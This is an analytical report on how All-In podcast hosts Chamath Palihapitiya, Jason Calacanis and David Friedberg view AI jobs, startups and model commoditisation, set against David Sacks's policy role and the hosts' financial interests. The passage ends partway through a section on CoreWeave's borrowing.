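# The AI views of Chamath Palihapitiya, Jason Calacanis and David Friedberg

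## The three hosts, their interests and the position of David Sacks

*All-In* is an American podcast about business, technology and politics. Its four hosts, Chamath Palihapitiya, Jason Calacanis, David Friedberg and David Sacks, are venture capitalists, who buy shares in young private companies in the hope that a few will grow enormously. AI has become one of the show's main subjects. The hosts own stakes in AI companies, and two of them also advise President Donald Trump. Sacks coordinated AI policy in the White House until March 2026, so it makes sense to compare the other three hosts' positions with his.

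### What each host does and owns

Palihapitiya helped build Facebook as an executive, then left for venture capital and now heads Social Capital. Since June 2026 he has also been chief executive of 8090 Labs, which sells large companies a system in which programmers and AI agents build software together. In *Why we raised our Series A*, Palihapitiya (2026) announced on 29 June that 8090 had raised $135 million, with the business-software company Salesforce as lead investor. He called AI potentially "the grand equalizer" and wrote that 8090's work mattered even more than what he had helped build at Facebook. Ramesh (2026) reports in *Chamath Palihapitiya takes CEO role at AI startup 8090 Labs* that the company kept its valuation, revenue and customer count private. Outsiders therefore cannot work out what Palihapitiya's own share is worth from the $135 million that investors put in.

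His older AI investment, Groq, has already paid off. The company designs chips for inference, which means running trained AI models. (It has no connection with Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot.) According to BetaKit's *Groq’s staggering Nvidia deal has strong Canadian connections*, Social Capital led Groq's $10 million funding round in 2017 and joined a $60 million round the next year, and Palihapitiya sat on the board until 2021. On 24 December 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion to license Groq's designs and hire many of its key staff. Warren and Blumenthal (2026), two Democratic senators, described those terms in a letter asking Nvidia whether it had structured the deal this way to avoid antitrust scrutiny. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), which lists Social Capital among Groq's backers, most shareholders would be paid at the $20 billion valuation, with about 85% paid at once,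 10% in mid-2026 and the rest at the end of that year.

None of these accounts gives the size of Social Capital's stake. In a 2016 memo, Palihapitiya argued for investing at a valuation of $25 million before the new money. If the round closed at that price, $10 million bought 10/35 of the company, or about 29%. Social Capital shared the round with at least one other firm, so that figure is a rough ceiling on its first purchase. Groq went on to raise about $3.3 billion, which would have considerably reduced the early investors' share, but even a few per cent of $20 billion is a large sum. Palihapitiya had more money at stake in Groq when he talked about chips before the deal than he has now, because most of the payments have been made and their price is settled.

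Calacanis moderates the show and invests in startups at their earliest stage through his firm, Launch. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Autonomous agents*, he is best known for a $25,000 investment in Uber that became $100 million in equity. A 4,000-fold gain like that can make up for many failed investments. If AI lets more people start companies cheaply, Calacanis will have more startups to choose from, so he stands to gain whichever AI company does best.

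Friedberg has the least direct interest of the three. He used to run The Climate Corporation, a farm-technology company that became part of Monsanto, and now heads Ohalo, which breeds crops. He also has an investment firm, The Production Board. On 25 March 2026 Trump appointed him to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts who advise the White House. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) gives the council's focus as emerging technologies and what they mean for the American workforce, so AI's effect on jobs is part of Friedberg's official role. Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, counted one university scientist among the first 13 members, compared with eight of 15 during Trump's first term. Almost all the others are current or former chief executives of large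 technology companies.

The hosts' interests also overlap. Craft Ventures (Sacks's firm), The Production Board and Launch all invested in 8090 in its June 2026 round, in amounts that 8090 did not publish. So when Palihapitiya praises AI-written software on the show, the hosts all have a financial interest in the subject. They also have an interest in some subjects that look unrelated. In an episode shortly after 21 August 2026, for example, they discussed Salesforce's earnings, strategy and leadership, about two months after Salesforce led 8090's round.

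None of this refutes anything the hosts say. An investor who profits when AI gets cheaper can be quite right that AI is getting cheaper. What an interest does is tell a listener which claims to check first, and which way an error would probably lean. Palihapitiya has supplied a good illustration himself. He used to sponsor SPACs, shell companies that list on a stock exchange and then merge with a private business, and several of his did badly for the people who bought the shares. In June 2026 he conceded that his incentives had been "grossly misaligned", since he got paid for doing a deal whatever happened next, as The Next Web's *Chamath Palihapitiya* (2026) recounts. He still denied that he had judged the deals badly when he made them. Both things could be true, and an outsider could settle the second only by looking at the deals. (Shares in his new SPAC vest for him only if the merged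 company trades 50% above its listing price.)

### Sacks in and out of government

Sacks, a former PayPal executive, co-founded Craft Ventures in 2017. In December 2024, Trump named him White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, an informal Washington term for an official who coordinates policy on one subject. He served as a special government employee, a temporary status that allows up to 130 days' work in any 12 months. Only days worked count toward the limit, as Bose explained for Reuters, so Sacks could hold the post for more than a year. He announced on 26 March 2026 that his allotted time had run out.

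The status comes with looser ethics rules. A letter from Senator Warren's office (2025) noted that private firms may pay such employees for time they spend working for the government. Craft moved to sell its stakes in Meta and in Musk's company xAI when Sacks began advising the White House. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) still accuses him of steering AI policy to benefit the industry while holding extensive investments in it. Craft invested in 8090 three months after he stepped down as czar.

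He has kept official positions since. He co-chairs the science council on which Friedberg sits, and in October 2026 Trump appointed him to a new AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force". According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), the task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. The report is therefore due by about 1 February 2027.

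His position comes down to four claims:

- Forecasts of mass job loss are overblown, and AI will add jobs.
- Open models protect users' freedom. (The hosts usually mean open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.)
- Existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, is real, but losing to China is a risk as well.
- Safety rules can serve the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, by keeping smaller competitors out. Economists call this regulatory capture.

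In practice, Sacks has given much more weight to competition with China than to the risk of catastrophe. In September 2026 he told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that worry about AI was "becoming a panic". Yet as czar he presided over looser limits on AI chip shipments to China. That is consistent with his concern about China only if selling the chips does more for America's lead than for Chinese developers.

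In August 2025, Sacks argued the jobs claim in a long post on X, which Lichtenberg (2025) went through point by point in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*. ("Doomer" is the hosts' dismissive word for people who warn of catastrophe from AI.) Sacks began with a scenario he thought had failed to happen, in which one model starts to improve itself and leaves every competitor behind. He wrote that the leading models were instead "clustering around similar performance benchmarks" and overtaking one another with each release. He also said that open models offered 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost, and that startups would benefit from this by adapting general-purpose models to particular trades.

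He then argued that models needed context and heavy prompting at work, that somebody had to verify their output, and that the process had to be repeated several times before a business got any value from it. Models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives, so a person had to begin and finish each task, while AI did the middle. He concluded that predictions of apocalyptic job loss were "as overhyped as AGI itself". AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

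Only part of Sacks's argument bears on jobs. Competition among labs affects who holds power over the technology, but a clerk can be replaced whether there is one good model or five. The jobs case rests on the need for human supervision, and there Sacks was describing the models of August 2025. His argument gets weaker with every task that a model can finish unsupervised. He also quoted with approval the saying that you won't lose your job to AI but to someone who uses AI better, which implicitly concedes that somebody still loses the job. Sacks was denying a collapse in total employment, not the displacement of particular workers.

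Lichtenberg contrasted the essay with a count by the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas, in which layoffs jumped 140% in July 2025 and nearly half were connected to AI and "technological updates". One month of data is weak evidence, and "technological updates" can include much more than AI.

### Why the podcast matters in Washington

When Axios interviewed Palihapitiya in June 2026, it wrote that his opinions "carry weight in The White House and with hundreds of thousands" of listeners. Three months later, Basu (2026) reported in Axios's *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* that Trump's approach to AI increasingly reflected the podcast's influence and that the show's network of investors was supplying the White House with ideas and people.

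Much of Basu's evidence concerns people. Sacks kept direct access to the president after he left his post. He and Friedberg, half of the podcast's regular cast, both sit on the science council. Palihapitiya was mentioned as a candidate for a new AI czar's job. In September, the AI researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a public warning about extinction, and the hosts spent much of their next episode presenting the alarm as an organised campaign. Three days after that episode, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, interrupted an on-stage interview at the *All-In* Summit to take a call from Trump. Trump told a cheering audience that fears of AI catastrophe were a "hoax".

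There is less evidence that the network changed a decision, but Basu has one good case. In May 2026, the capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model worried White House officials enough that they considered a 90-day review of frontier models before release. Sacks and industry leaders objected that three months was an eternity in AI and that the delay could help China. Trump then weakened the plan. The order of events fits Basu's thesis, though industry leaders objected too, and AI companies have their own ways of reaching a president. The case is better evidence of Sacks's personal influence than of the podcast's, which is harder to isolate. His circle talks in public on the podcast, so listeners can hear the arguments that officials may be hearing in private.

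Asked about the contact, the White House spokesman Kush Desai said that Trump listened to a variety of experts and that his open line of communication with technology leaders had widened America's lead.

Some limits became clear in the following weeks. Palihapitiya did not become czar; the job went to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Duster, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*). Sacks got a seat on the task force, but Clayton and three other officials lead it. The task force may have little power anyway, since it has no statutory authority or budget (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

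The hosts also disagree about Trump. Calacanis often criticises him over Iran and inflation, and Basu calls Calacanis the show's political outlier. Even Sacks said in March 2026, while still in his post, that the United States should "declare victory and get out" of the Iran war. Columbia Journalism Review describes the show as "accelerationist", meaning that it favours rapid, unregulated growth in AI. That is fair as a general description, but it is a poor guide to any one host's view on a particular question.

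### How far to trust the record

Sacks's essay is something of an exception. The hosts have expressed most of their views on AI aloud, in fast conversation, and the written version is usually an automatic transcript. Transcription software is fairly good at recognizing words but much worse at identifying who spoke them. In one transcript of the episode of 31 May 2025, Sacks's words appear under Palihapitiya's name and Friedberg's under Sacks's. Anyone quoting from it without checking would attribute a White House official's views to a private investor. A transcript of the episode of 29 May 2026 identifies speakers only by letter, with A for Calacanis, B for Sacks, C for Palihapitiya and D for a guest, the investor Bill Gurley. The safest way to tell who is talking is from context, such as when one host answers another by name or mentions his own company.

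The episode summaries on the All-In website look machine-written and can get names wrong. One mentions a "Grock Bot", which is presumably Musk's Grok, but Groq sounds the same, and Palihapitiya made money from Groq. The summaries are useful for little beyond dates and topics. For example, the one for 21 August 2026 notes that Friedberg "addresses AI safety and transparency" but doesn't indicate whether he wants more of either.

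Readers can misjudge the hosts' views even from a correct transcript, because the hosts joke, provoke and try out arguments they may not hold. In the episode about Coxon, Palihapitiya proposed to "steel-man the other side", meaning to put the opposing case as strongly as possible, and then asked about "the game theory on the psyop". Columbia Journalism Review took him to be suggesting a broad effort to sink the AI industry. That reading is reasonable, but he was asking a question as part of an exercise he had announced. Silence is even harder to interpret. Friedberg is not among the four speakers of 29 May 2026, and his absence does not indicate that he agreed with them.

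## Whether AI will cost people their jobs

The hosts keep coming back to AI and employment. Calacanis introduced the subject in All-In's *Pope vs AI, Anthropic's Digital God, AI Job Loss Narrative Flips* (2026), the episode of 29 May, as their sixteenth discussion of it in 18 months. They often talk past one another, because "job loss" can mean at least four things:

- Displacement: particular people lose particular work to a technology, whatever happens to total employment.
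- Net job loss: total employment falls, after counting new jobs against lost ones.
- AI washing: companies blame AI for layoffs that have other causes, such as earlier overhiring.
- Weaker graduate hiring: companies recruit fewer beginners because AI helps existing staff do beginners' work.

A person can consistently believe that AI will displace workers but not reduce the total number of jobs. Weaker graduate hiring is the easiest of the four to miss, because a company can stop hiring beginners without laying anyone off.

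| | Displacement | Net job loss | AI washing | Weaker graduate hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calacanis | Yes: drivers, package sorters, middle managers | Possible for some years, though he expects the economy to grow | Explains the layoffs just after the pandemic, but not those of 2026 | Yes in 2025; in 2026 he said graduates who know AI find work more easily |
| Friedberg | Yes, but better work replaces it | No | No clear statement | No clear statement |
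| Palihapitiya | Work changes; nobody knows about drivers | No | Yes, the main cause of technology layoffs | Yes, in May 2025 |
| Sacks | Few whole jobs, perhaps driving and basic customer support | No, he expects gains | Yes | Undecided; AI may help beginners most |

### Friedberg's argument from investment

Friedberg made the most systematic case against net job loss on 31 May 2025, in the All-In episode *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside*. He said AI lets one software engineer write perhaps 20 to 50 times as much code, so an employer gets far more for each dollar of salary. He argued that these higher returns attract more investment, which pays for new projects that need workers. He concluded that "the premise that AI destroys jobs is wrong" and that the economy would gain far more jobs than it lost.

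The last step of Friedberg's argument is weak. An investor with extra money can spend it on people or on more AI, and will hire only as long as a person adds more than the same money would add in computing power. He didn't explain why people would keep adding more.

His argument also requires customers to buy much more of the product. If engineers become 20 times as productive, employers need as many engineers as before only if customers buy 20 times as much software. Economists call the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1% the price elasticity of demand. Suppose that labour is the only cost, that competition passes every saving on to buyers, and that the elasticity is a constant *e*. When productivity rises by a factor of *k*, employment in that trade is multiplied by *k* to the power (*e* − 1). If *k* is 20, employment rises by about 82% with an elasticity of 1.2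 and falls by about 45% with an elasticity of 0.8. So the same technology can create jobs in one trade and destroy them in another, depending on how much more people buy when the price drops.

People won't eat twice as many lunches because lunch costs half as much, so in trades like catering, Friedberg expects customers to spend the savings elsewhere or work less. He imagined an $8 latte falling to $2, and families keeping up their standard of living on 30 hours' work a week instead of 60. The $2 latte is too hopeful, because if wages make up a third of the price, a café that got rid of all its staff could cut it only to about $5.33. Cheaper goods are also most useful to people who still have an income, and they wouldn't make up for the lost wages of a driver who has no work at all.

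Calacanis accepted that earlier generations had moved from farms to factories, but objected that AI was moving faster than industrialisation had. He allowed that more code might mean more coders, but said "there's not gonna be more driving to be done". Friedberg answered that "the velocity is greater, but the benefit will be faster", and pointed out that Uber's drivers had done other jobs before Uber existed.

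That reply works better for the country as a whole than for the driver. The driver loses a wage all at once, while each passenger gains a little from cheaper transport. The benefit makes up for the loss only if it reaches the same people, and speeding it up doesn't ensure that.

Sacks supported Friedberg with an argument he credited to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella: if AI were powerful enough to put 10–20% of knowledge workers out of work, it would also have to make the economy grow by about 10% a year. Friedberg took this to mean "more income for everyone", but the economy could grow that much while company owners received nearly all of the increase.

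Friedberg sounded less certain in April 2026, when he said on the podcast *Modern Wisdom* that he saw "a risk of too much change too fast", which might break the social order (transcribed in The Singju Post, 2026). He still expected new industries to replace the old ones, as motels and petrol stations had followed the car. This time he also addressed who would own the machines, suggesting that anyone might keep a robot in the garage and have it build custom bicycles to sell online.

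The bicycle shop might not earn much. If every household can own such a robot, thousands of them will offer bicycles, and competition will push the price down towards the cost of parts and electricity. Friedberg said in the same interview that every technology commoditises, meaning that rival products become so alike that buyers choose on price. The owner of a robot would still be better off than somebody with neither a robot nor a wage.

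The interviewer, Chris Williamson, worried that some people wouldn't have the initiative to start a business. Friedberg replied that everyone has it, and that schools, employers and governments have trained people out of using it. He cited people who earn money on Etsy and Instagram, but these examples show only that many people have initiative, not that everyone does.

### Calacanis on displacement

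Calacanis regularly writes about job displacement in his newsletter. He titled the 21 June 2025 issue *Why We Don't Talk About Job Destruction*, adding "...but we must", and the 9 November issue *The Terror of the Great AI Displacement*. He made his boldest forecast between those two issues, telling *The Bulwark Podcast* that before 2030 Amazon would replace all its factory workers and drivers, and that the jobs at UPS and FedEx would go too. IBTimes UK's *'Every Amazon Worker, UPS, Gone, FedEx, Gone'* put the total at roughly 2.5 million jobs. By May 2026, he was saying that truck drivers had ten years before their jobs disappeared.

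Amazon's history so far doesn't fit the forecast well. According to Econlib, the company has more than a million robots and more than 1.5 million employees, nearly double its 2019 workforce. A company can add robots and workers at the same time. But the period since 2019 includes the pandemic boom in online shopping, so the growth doesn't show what Amazon will do when sales grow slowly and the robots improve.

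Calacanis also said on the show that Amazon itself had announced it would eliminate 600,000 future positions. In fact the company's automation plans leaked, as Del Rey (2025) notes in *Amazon’s layoffs and leaked AI plans beg the question*. Amazon's chief robotics technologist, Tye Brady, had earlier called the idea of a battle between robots and humans in its warehouses a "myth". A leaked plan may be better evidence of what managers intend than a public statement. Still, nobody yet holds a "future position", so leaving it unfilled displaces no one, though it does affect the people who would have applied.

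Calacanis described a similar change at his own firm in his February 2026 newsletter *OpenClaw & The Great Hiring Hiatus*. In 20 days, the firm had handed about 20% of its tasks to OpenClaw, open-source software that can act through a user's accounts to do things like send emails and place orders. He had 20 people and didn't expect to hire another for "at least a year or two", because he expected efficiency to rise by at least 10% a month, the equivalent of two new full-time staff. He called this "nirvana", since people could drop their chores. He also invited founders of OpenClaw-related startups to approach him for investment.

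The hiring freeze doesn't seem to have lasted. On the May episode, Calacanis said he was taking on trainee associates for a paid year and planned to do so every summer. Between 400 and 500 people had applied for six places. The trainees may cost less than ordinary staff, but he was still hiring people about three months after predicting he wouldn't hire anyone. If he can be that wrong about a 20-person firm he runs himself, his dates for the whole delivery industry could also be off by a wide margin.

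### Palihapitiya on graduates and overhiring

In May 2025, Palihapitiya said on All-In that graduate hiring had weakened because experienced staff could now use AI to do the routine work that companies used to give recent graduates. He compared a language model to autocomplete and said, "New grads were our autocomplete." He expected established companies to need fewer beginners, and advised graduates to learn the tools and then join a young company or start one. His own company, 8090, had about 30 people at the time, including a few senior mentors and many young programmers. A year later, it was recruiting more interns each quarter than it had full-time engineers.

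In May 2026 Palihapitiya gave a different explanation for layoffs. He said chief executives had hired too many people over the previous five or ten years, and AI gave them an excuse to correct the mistake. He thought Meta could have stayed at the 3,000 employees it had when he left, instead of growing to 90,000. He also said AI "hasn't done anything measurable yet", since no company could point to an improvement in its accounts. This claim is somewhat more credible because he sells AI software to large companies and would gain by saying the opposite.

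The two positions don't contradict each other, because one is about hiring and the other is about firing. Palihapitiya had also distinguished between the two in 2025, when Calacanis linked Microsoft's 6,000 job cuts to AI. Palihapitiya sided with Sacks, and both said the cuts had nothing to do with AI.

Palihapitiya's reasons are harder to reconcile. If AI lets experienced staff do the work of graduates, wage bills should eventually fall. He predicted a similar effect in 2025, when he said revenue per employee would rise. Perhaps the savings were still too small or too recent to appear in company accounts. But overhiring alone could also explain the shortage of graduate jobs, because a company with too many staff usually stops recruiting before it starts firing. Palihapitiya hasn't said how he would tell the two causes apart.

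In June 2026 Palihapitiya told Axios that the idea of an AI job apocalypse made an "incredible headline" but was at odds with history, because technology had repeatedly let people do more in a day. He guessed that 35 daily tasks might become 300 "over the next thousand years". Even if a robot could fix the sink, he argued, somebody would have to run the plumbing business. The interviewer, Dan Primack, was worried about whether his 15-year-old daughter's generation would find stable work. Palihapitiya asked whether he thought she would end up "a ward of the state". Even if Palihapitiya is right about the thousand-year trend, people starting their careers could still face a couple of bad decades.

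That month Palihapitiya also said that AI could change the relationship between labour and capital, and who funds society. This is consistent with his rejection of a jobs apocalypse, and may be more important. Taxes on wages pay for much of American government. If a growing share of income goes to the owners of companies and machines, public finances could come under strain even if nearly everyone has a job.

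### The dispute of 29 May 2026

Most of these disagreements came up on the May 2026 episode, when Bill Gurley sat in for Friedberg. Calacanis began with layoffs at Meta, which was cutting 8,000 people, and Cloudflare, which was cutting 1,100, about a fifth of its staff. He said both companies blamed AI. Sacks called these anecdotes and cited the Yale Budget Lab, which had found no discernible disruption to the labour market from AI in three years. Calacanis was indignant that anybody could call 8,000 lost jobs an anecdote.

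Calacanis had summarised an article in which David Solomon, the chief executive of Goldman Sachs, put the number of US jobs created and destroyed each year at 25 to 35 million. Even if every Meta cut fell in the United States, 8,000 jobs would be about 0.03% of the lower figure and 0.02% of the higher one, too small a change to be visible in any national total. Sacks was therefore right that Meta's layoffs don't demonstrate a national trend, but Calacanis was also right that healthy national figures don't rule out job losses from AI.

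Calacanis expected "low millions" of jobs to go over the next couple of years, a loss large enough to test against the data. Two million over two years would still be only 3–4% of the yearly turnover. But the American labour force is roughly 170 million people, so if those two million kept looking for work and found none, the unemployment rate would rise by more than a percentage point.

Sacks then asked whether Calacanis expected mass job loss "on net". Calacanis said job losses might rise in the short to medium term, and that displaced people would then have to learn new skills "or leave the workforce". He recalled lawyers who retired early because they wouldn't use computers. He also said the economy would grow, which could happen whether employment rose or fell.

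Calacanis's example of the lawyers shows a weakness in Sacks's evidence. Sacks relied on an unemployment rate of 4.3%, which he described as at or near the lowest of their lifetimes, though it had been 3.4% in early 2023. Statisticians count people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, so the rate leaves out a lawyer who gives up and retires at 55. The outcome Calacanis described could therefore be fairly common while the rate stayed low. The share of working-age people who have jobs would be a better test.

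Sacks had a stronger argument in software, the field where AI has advanced furthest. He said AI now wrote most code, yet job postings for developers had risen 15% in a year to a three-year high. Programmers had recorded 1.1 billion code changes on GitHub in the past month, compared with 1 billion in the whole of the previous year, and people still had to manage all that code. Friedberg's argument depends on this kind of growth in demand. But job postings don't measure employment, the three-year comparison excludes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, and the total doesn't show how many openings are for beginners. Calacanis agreed that software jobs would grow, but he expected product managers and middle managers to lose jobs because AI could increasingly do their work of tracking other people's progress.

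The hosts disagreed about AI washing, the practice of blaming AI for layoffs that have other causes. Calacanis took chief executives at their word. Sacks replied that Meta had linked its cuts to the cost of its investments and hadn't said AI was doing the work. If so, neither man's account quite fits the cuts, because Meta would be eliminating jobs to help pay for AI without having replaced the employees with software.

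Sacks had better evidence in the case of Block, Jack Dorsey's payments company. Dorsey attributed a 50% staff cut to AI, but within a day financial analysts objected that Block had been overstaffed since the pandemic. Sacks also mentioned a securities lawyer who warned that falsely attributing layoffs to AI could be fraud. Chief executives would rather look ahead of the times than admit they hired badly, so their statements crediting AI need other evidence to support them.

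Calacanis conceded that overhiring explained the job cuts of the first two or three years after the pandemic. But by 2026, he said, the AI tools worked, and two people could now ship a product that used to need 12. Palihapitiya hadn't seen this at the large companies he dealt with. Calacanis called those companies "the slowest adopters", and Palihapitiya replied that they were "where all the jobs are". Each was generalising from his own customers or investments, and both may have described them accurately.

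Calacanis thought the change was furthest along at startups. Walker (2025), in *Are Amazon Layoffs Really About AI Replacing Workers*, answered an earlier claim by Calacanis with data from Carta, which keeps share records for private companies. Startup layoffs were still falling slowly in November 2025. This is some evidence against a wave of firing, but layoff counts don't include startups that never hire, as Calacanis planned to do three months later.

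Gurley questioned the forecast about drivers. He argued that a fleet with no human drivers wouldn't make economic sense, and that humans might still do about half the driving while use of such services rose steeply. The number of drivers could then stay level or grow. Demand would have to double for the number to stay level. That is possible for taxis if fares fall far enough, but less likely for lorries, because freight volume depends mostly on how much people buy.

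### Labour data from 2026

The best-known research supports Sacks's view on total employment and Palihapitiya's 2025 view on graduates. In August 2026 the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson and his colleagues updated their study of AI and employment. "There is still no sign of economy-wide job destruction," he told the *Washington Post*, in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026). He expected an unremarkable unemployment rate in 2030, even if AI became much more capable. But he found "real, persistent and widening" effects on entry-level jobs, and warned that companies that stop hiring beginners will later run short of experienced people. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* also reported that cuts were falling disproportionately on early-career workers.

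This makes the hosts' optimistic remarks about graduates look incomplete. On the May 2026 episode, Sacks called proficiency in Anthropic's Claude probably the most marketable skill in the economy, and Calacanis said young people who used such tools found it much easier to get a job. Graduates who use these tools may well have an advantage over those who don't, even as openings shrink for all of them. Calacanis's scheme had about 75 applicants for every place.

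In May 2025 Sacks said very few jobs were simple enough for AI to eliminate completely, and gave driving and perhaps basic customer support as examples. Brynjolfsson's findings are consistent with that view, since employers can hire fewer beginners without any occupation disappearing. But Calacanis's description of the transition as "painful" is more accurate for people who can't get a first job.

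### Public anger after the November elections

All four hosts discussed the Republicans' losses in an episode released the weekend after the November 2026 elections. Sacks blamed a "narrative around affordability" that had left voters in "a very ornery mood". He said the economy was "quite good", but that what mattered was how good people thought it was. Calacanis saw anger among "the bottom half of non-equity holders", by which he seems to have meant people who own no shares, and suggested abolishing taxes below a certain income. Palihapitiya wanted "the wage earning class to feel more ownership" of the American economy.

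Koebler (2026) ridiculed the discussion in *Silicon Valley Podcast Hosts Try to Understand Why Regular People Are Mad*, an article for the technology site 404 Media. He accused the hosts of treating anger at oligarchs as a perception problem without noticing that they were the oligarchs. He disputed Sacks's account of the economy with survey data indicating that more than half of Americans couldn't afford to build an emergency fund or save for the future.

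Koebler is openly contemptuous and picks the most awkward quotations, but his objection to Sacks is sound. An economy can do well on average while most households struggle, just as total employment can hold up while beginners struggle to find a first job. The criticism is less fair to Calacanis and Palihapitiya, who had at least noticed that the angry voters lived on wages and owned little. Palihapitiya's remark follows from what he had said in June about labour and capital, although he spoke of helping wage earners to *feel* more ownership, which they could do without owning more. None of the remarks Koebler quotes is about AI, and voters' anger about prices doesn't show whether they think AI is taking their jobs.

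## Startups, computing power and electricity

Calacanis thinks many people who lose their jobs to AI should start companies. On the All-In episode of 29 May 2026, he predicted a "Cambrian explosion in startups", in which people laid off by Amazon or Meta would form companies of five or ten people and might double their salaries. His co-hosts expect other winners. Palihapitiya has picked large regulated companies and, more recently, whoever controls electricity. Sacks has worried that one AI lab could take almost the whole market.

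### Small companies in regulated markets

Palihapitiya answered that no startup would put JP Morgan out of business, and that he would also bet on Boeing and the established drug makers. He imagined a founder going to the Food and Drug Administration without a team and explaining, "I do it all." He said society wants "safety, predictability, governance, auditability" in such industries.

His argument is strongest in industries where software was never the main obstacle. A new bank needs capital and a licence, and a new drug needs years of clinical trials, however quickly the company can write code.

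Calacanis cited SpaceX as a rival to Boeing and pointed out that self-driving vehicles were entering trucking and taxis, which are also heavily regulated. Uber, his most famous investment, is an even better example. But SpaceX and Uber needed thousands of employees and billions of dollars, so they are poor evidence of what a company of five or ten people can do. Calacanis partly conceded the point by agreeing that drugs were different from "software and services".

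A small company can also do well by selling to incumbents instead of displacing them. Calacanis's incubator helped start Abacus, which makes hardware for running AI on a customer's own premises. He said the hardware had sold out, with demand from insurers and healthcare companies. Palihapitiya's 8090 also sells to large companies.

Gurley argued that customers end up with most of the gain from efficiency, because when one company learns to do more with less, a competitor does the same and cuts its prices. He was talking about large companies, but startups are at least as exposed to this competition. If two people can build a product that used to take 12, as Calacanis says, another two can build a competing product.

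In November 2023 Palihapitiya, a venture capitalist, said AI might produce tens or hundreds of millions of startups with one or two people each, and saw a "reasonable case" that the venture capitalist's job would then disappear. He imagined an automated system making investments of $100,000 to $500,000, after which the successful companies would raise $100 million or $200 million (Mollman, 2023, *Chamath Palihapitiya says there’s a ‘reasonable case’ to make’...*).

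A month later he gave an example, reported in Mollman's *Chamath Palihapitiya says venture capitalists also face disruption from AI* (2023). A startup with $2 million used to hire seven people and last 18 months, but now it could hire three or four and last four years. Halving the staff would make the money last only about three years, so the rest of the saving would have to come from lower pay, and he did mention hiring programmers in cheaper countries. Founders could then keep more of their shares. He said that half of a $100 million company is worth more than 18% of some other company, which is true only if the other company is worth less than about $278 million.

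Palihapitiya's prediction about small teams fits what Calacanis now reports. His prediction about venture capital looks doubtful, since his own company, 8090, raised $135 million in June 2026, partly from his co-hosts' firms. But his 2023 scheme allowed for large, late investments like that one. He expected automation to replace the small, early investments, which Calacanis still makes for a living.

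### Commoditisation or monopoly

Palihapitiya also doubts that the frontier labs can keep their advantage. In May 2026 he cited a test in which the company Rogo tried the leading models on a financial analyst's work. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored within about 0.3 percentage points of one another. He concluded that models were "getting commoditized way too quickly" and asked what return investors would get on the trillions of dollars going into them.

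This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Anthropic makes two of the three models, so the test shows a near-tie between only two companies. Scores are also close when a test is too easy to separate a good model from a better one. The passage Palihapitiya read aloud included the words "read superficially", which suggests that Rogo saw differences that the total scores didn't show.

His argument also suits his business. 8090's software sits between a client and the AI models, and can "hot swap" one model for another. He said large companies wanted this because they were afraid of committing to one lab just before another overtook it, and of a lab cutting them off over its terms of service. His example of being cut off was a Canadian hospital that follows Canada's euthanasia laws and uses an American model whose maker objects. 8090 does best when the models are close and the lead keeps changing,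 because clients would have little reason to pay for switching if the models were identical or if one were always best.

But Palihapitiya's own spending suggests that he doesn't see Claude as a commodity he could buy more cheaply elsewhere. He said on the same episode that he had hit his Claude usage limit the day before and paid another couple of thousand dollars. He was "so angry", but did it "because it's so good".

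He also expected the cost of a training run to fall from $10 billion to $10 million. His main evidence was Elon Musk's announcement that rewritten training software ran about ten times faster. A tenfold saving would lower the cost to $1 billion, and reaching $10 million would require a further hundredfold reduction.

Friedberg had drawn a similar conclusion from the history of the internet. In the April 2026 interview published by The Singju Post, he recalled people fearing that Cisco, which made the switches that direct internet traffic, would control everything. He expected AI to spread in the same way, and said startups were already working to cut the cost of a model's output a thousandfold.

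Sacks was more worried about a monopoly. He said Anthropic seemed to be pulling away from OpenAI, and that most technology markets had ended up with one or two dominant companies. If two companies start with equal revenue, and one grows tenfold a year while the other grows threefold, their revenues after two years are in a ratio of 100 to 9, which gives the leader about 92% of the total.

That calculation leaves out everyone else. Sacks counted five frontier labs, and if the other four grew threefold from the same start, the leader's share would be 100/136, or about 74%. The head start matters less than how long the gap in growth lasts. Sacks said it might not last two years, because competitors would respond and Anthropic could run short of computing power. His warning is also in tension with his August 2025 essay, in which he argued that the leading models were converging.

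On the episode of 17 October 2026, the hosts discussed leaked figures for Anthropic's third quarter. 鲍 published the discussion in Chinese translation in *AI泡沫破了吗？* ("Has the AI bubble burst?"), so the sense of the remarks is more reliable than the wording. Quarterly revenue was reportedly $16.8 billion, and net revenue retention was 900%, meaning that existing customers were paying nine times as much as a year earlier. These figures are some evidence that Sacks's tenfold growth rate was still realistic, although Anthropic's market share also depended on how fast its competitors grew.

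The adjusted gross margin was 85%, which is hard to reconcile with commoditisation. When buyers choose on price, sellers have to charge something close to their costs. But a shortage can also keep margins high, even when products are similar. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz, sitting in for Friedberg, said Amazon's chief executive had told him that computing supply wouldn't return to normal before the end of 2028. Margins will be a fairer test of Palihapitiya's theory once customers can easily find another supplier.

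### CoreWeave and the cost of borrowing

The same shortage has helped companies that rent out AI chips, but several of them bought the chips with borrowed money. CoreWeave, the main example, signs a long contract with a customer such as Microsoft, puts the contract and the chips into a separate entity that it calls a "box", and borrows against them. The customer's payments first cover the data centre, electricity, interest and repayments, and CoreWeave gets what is left.

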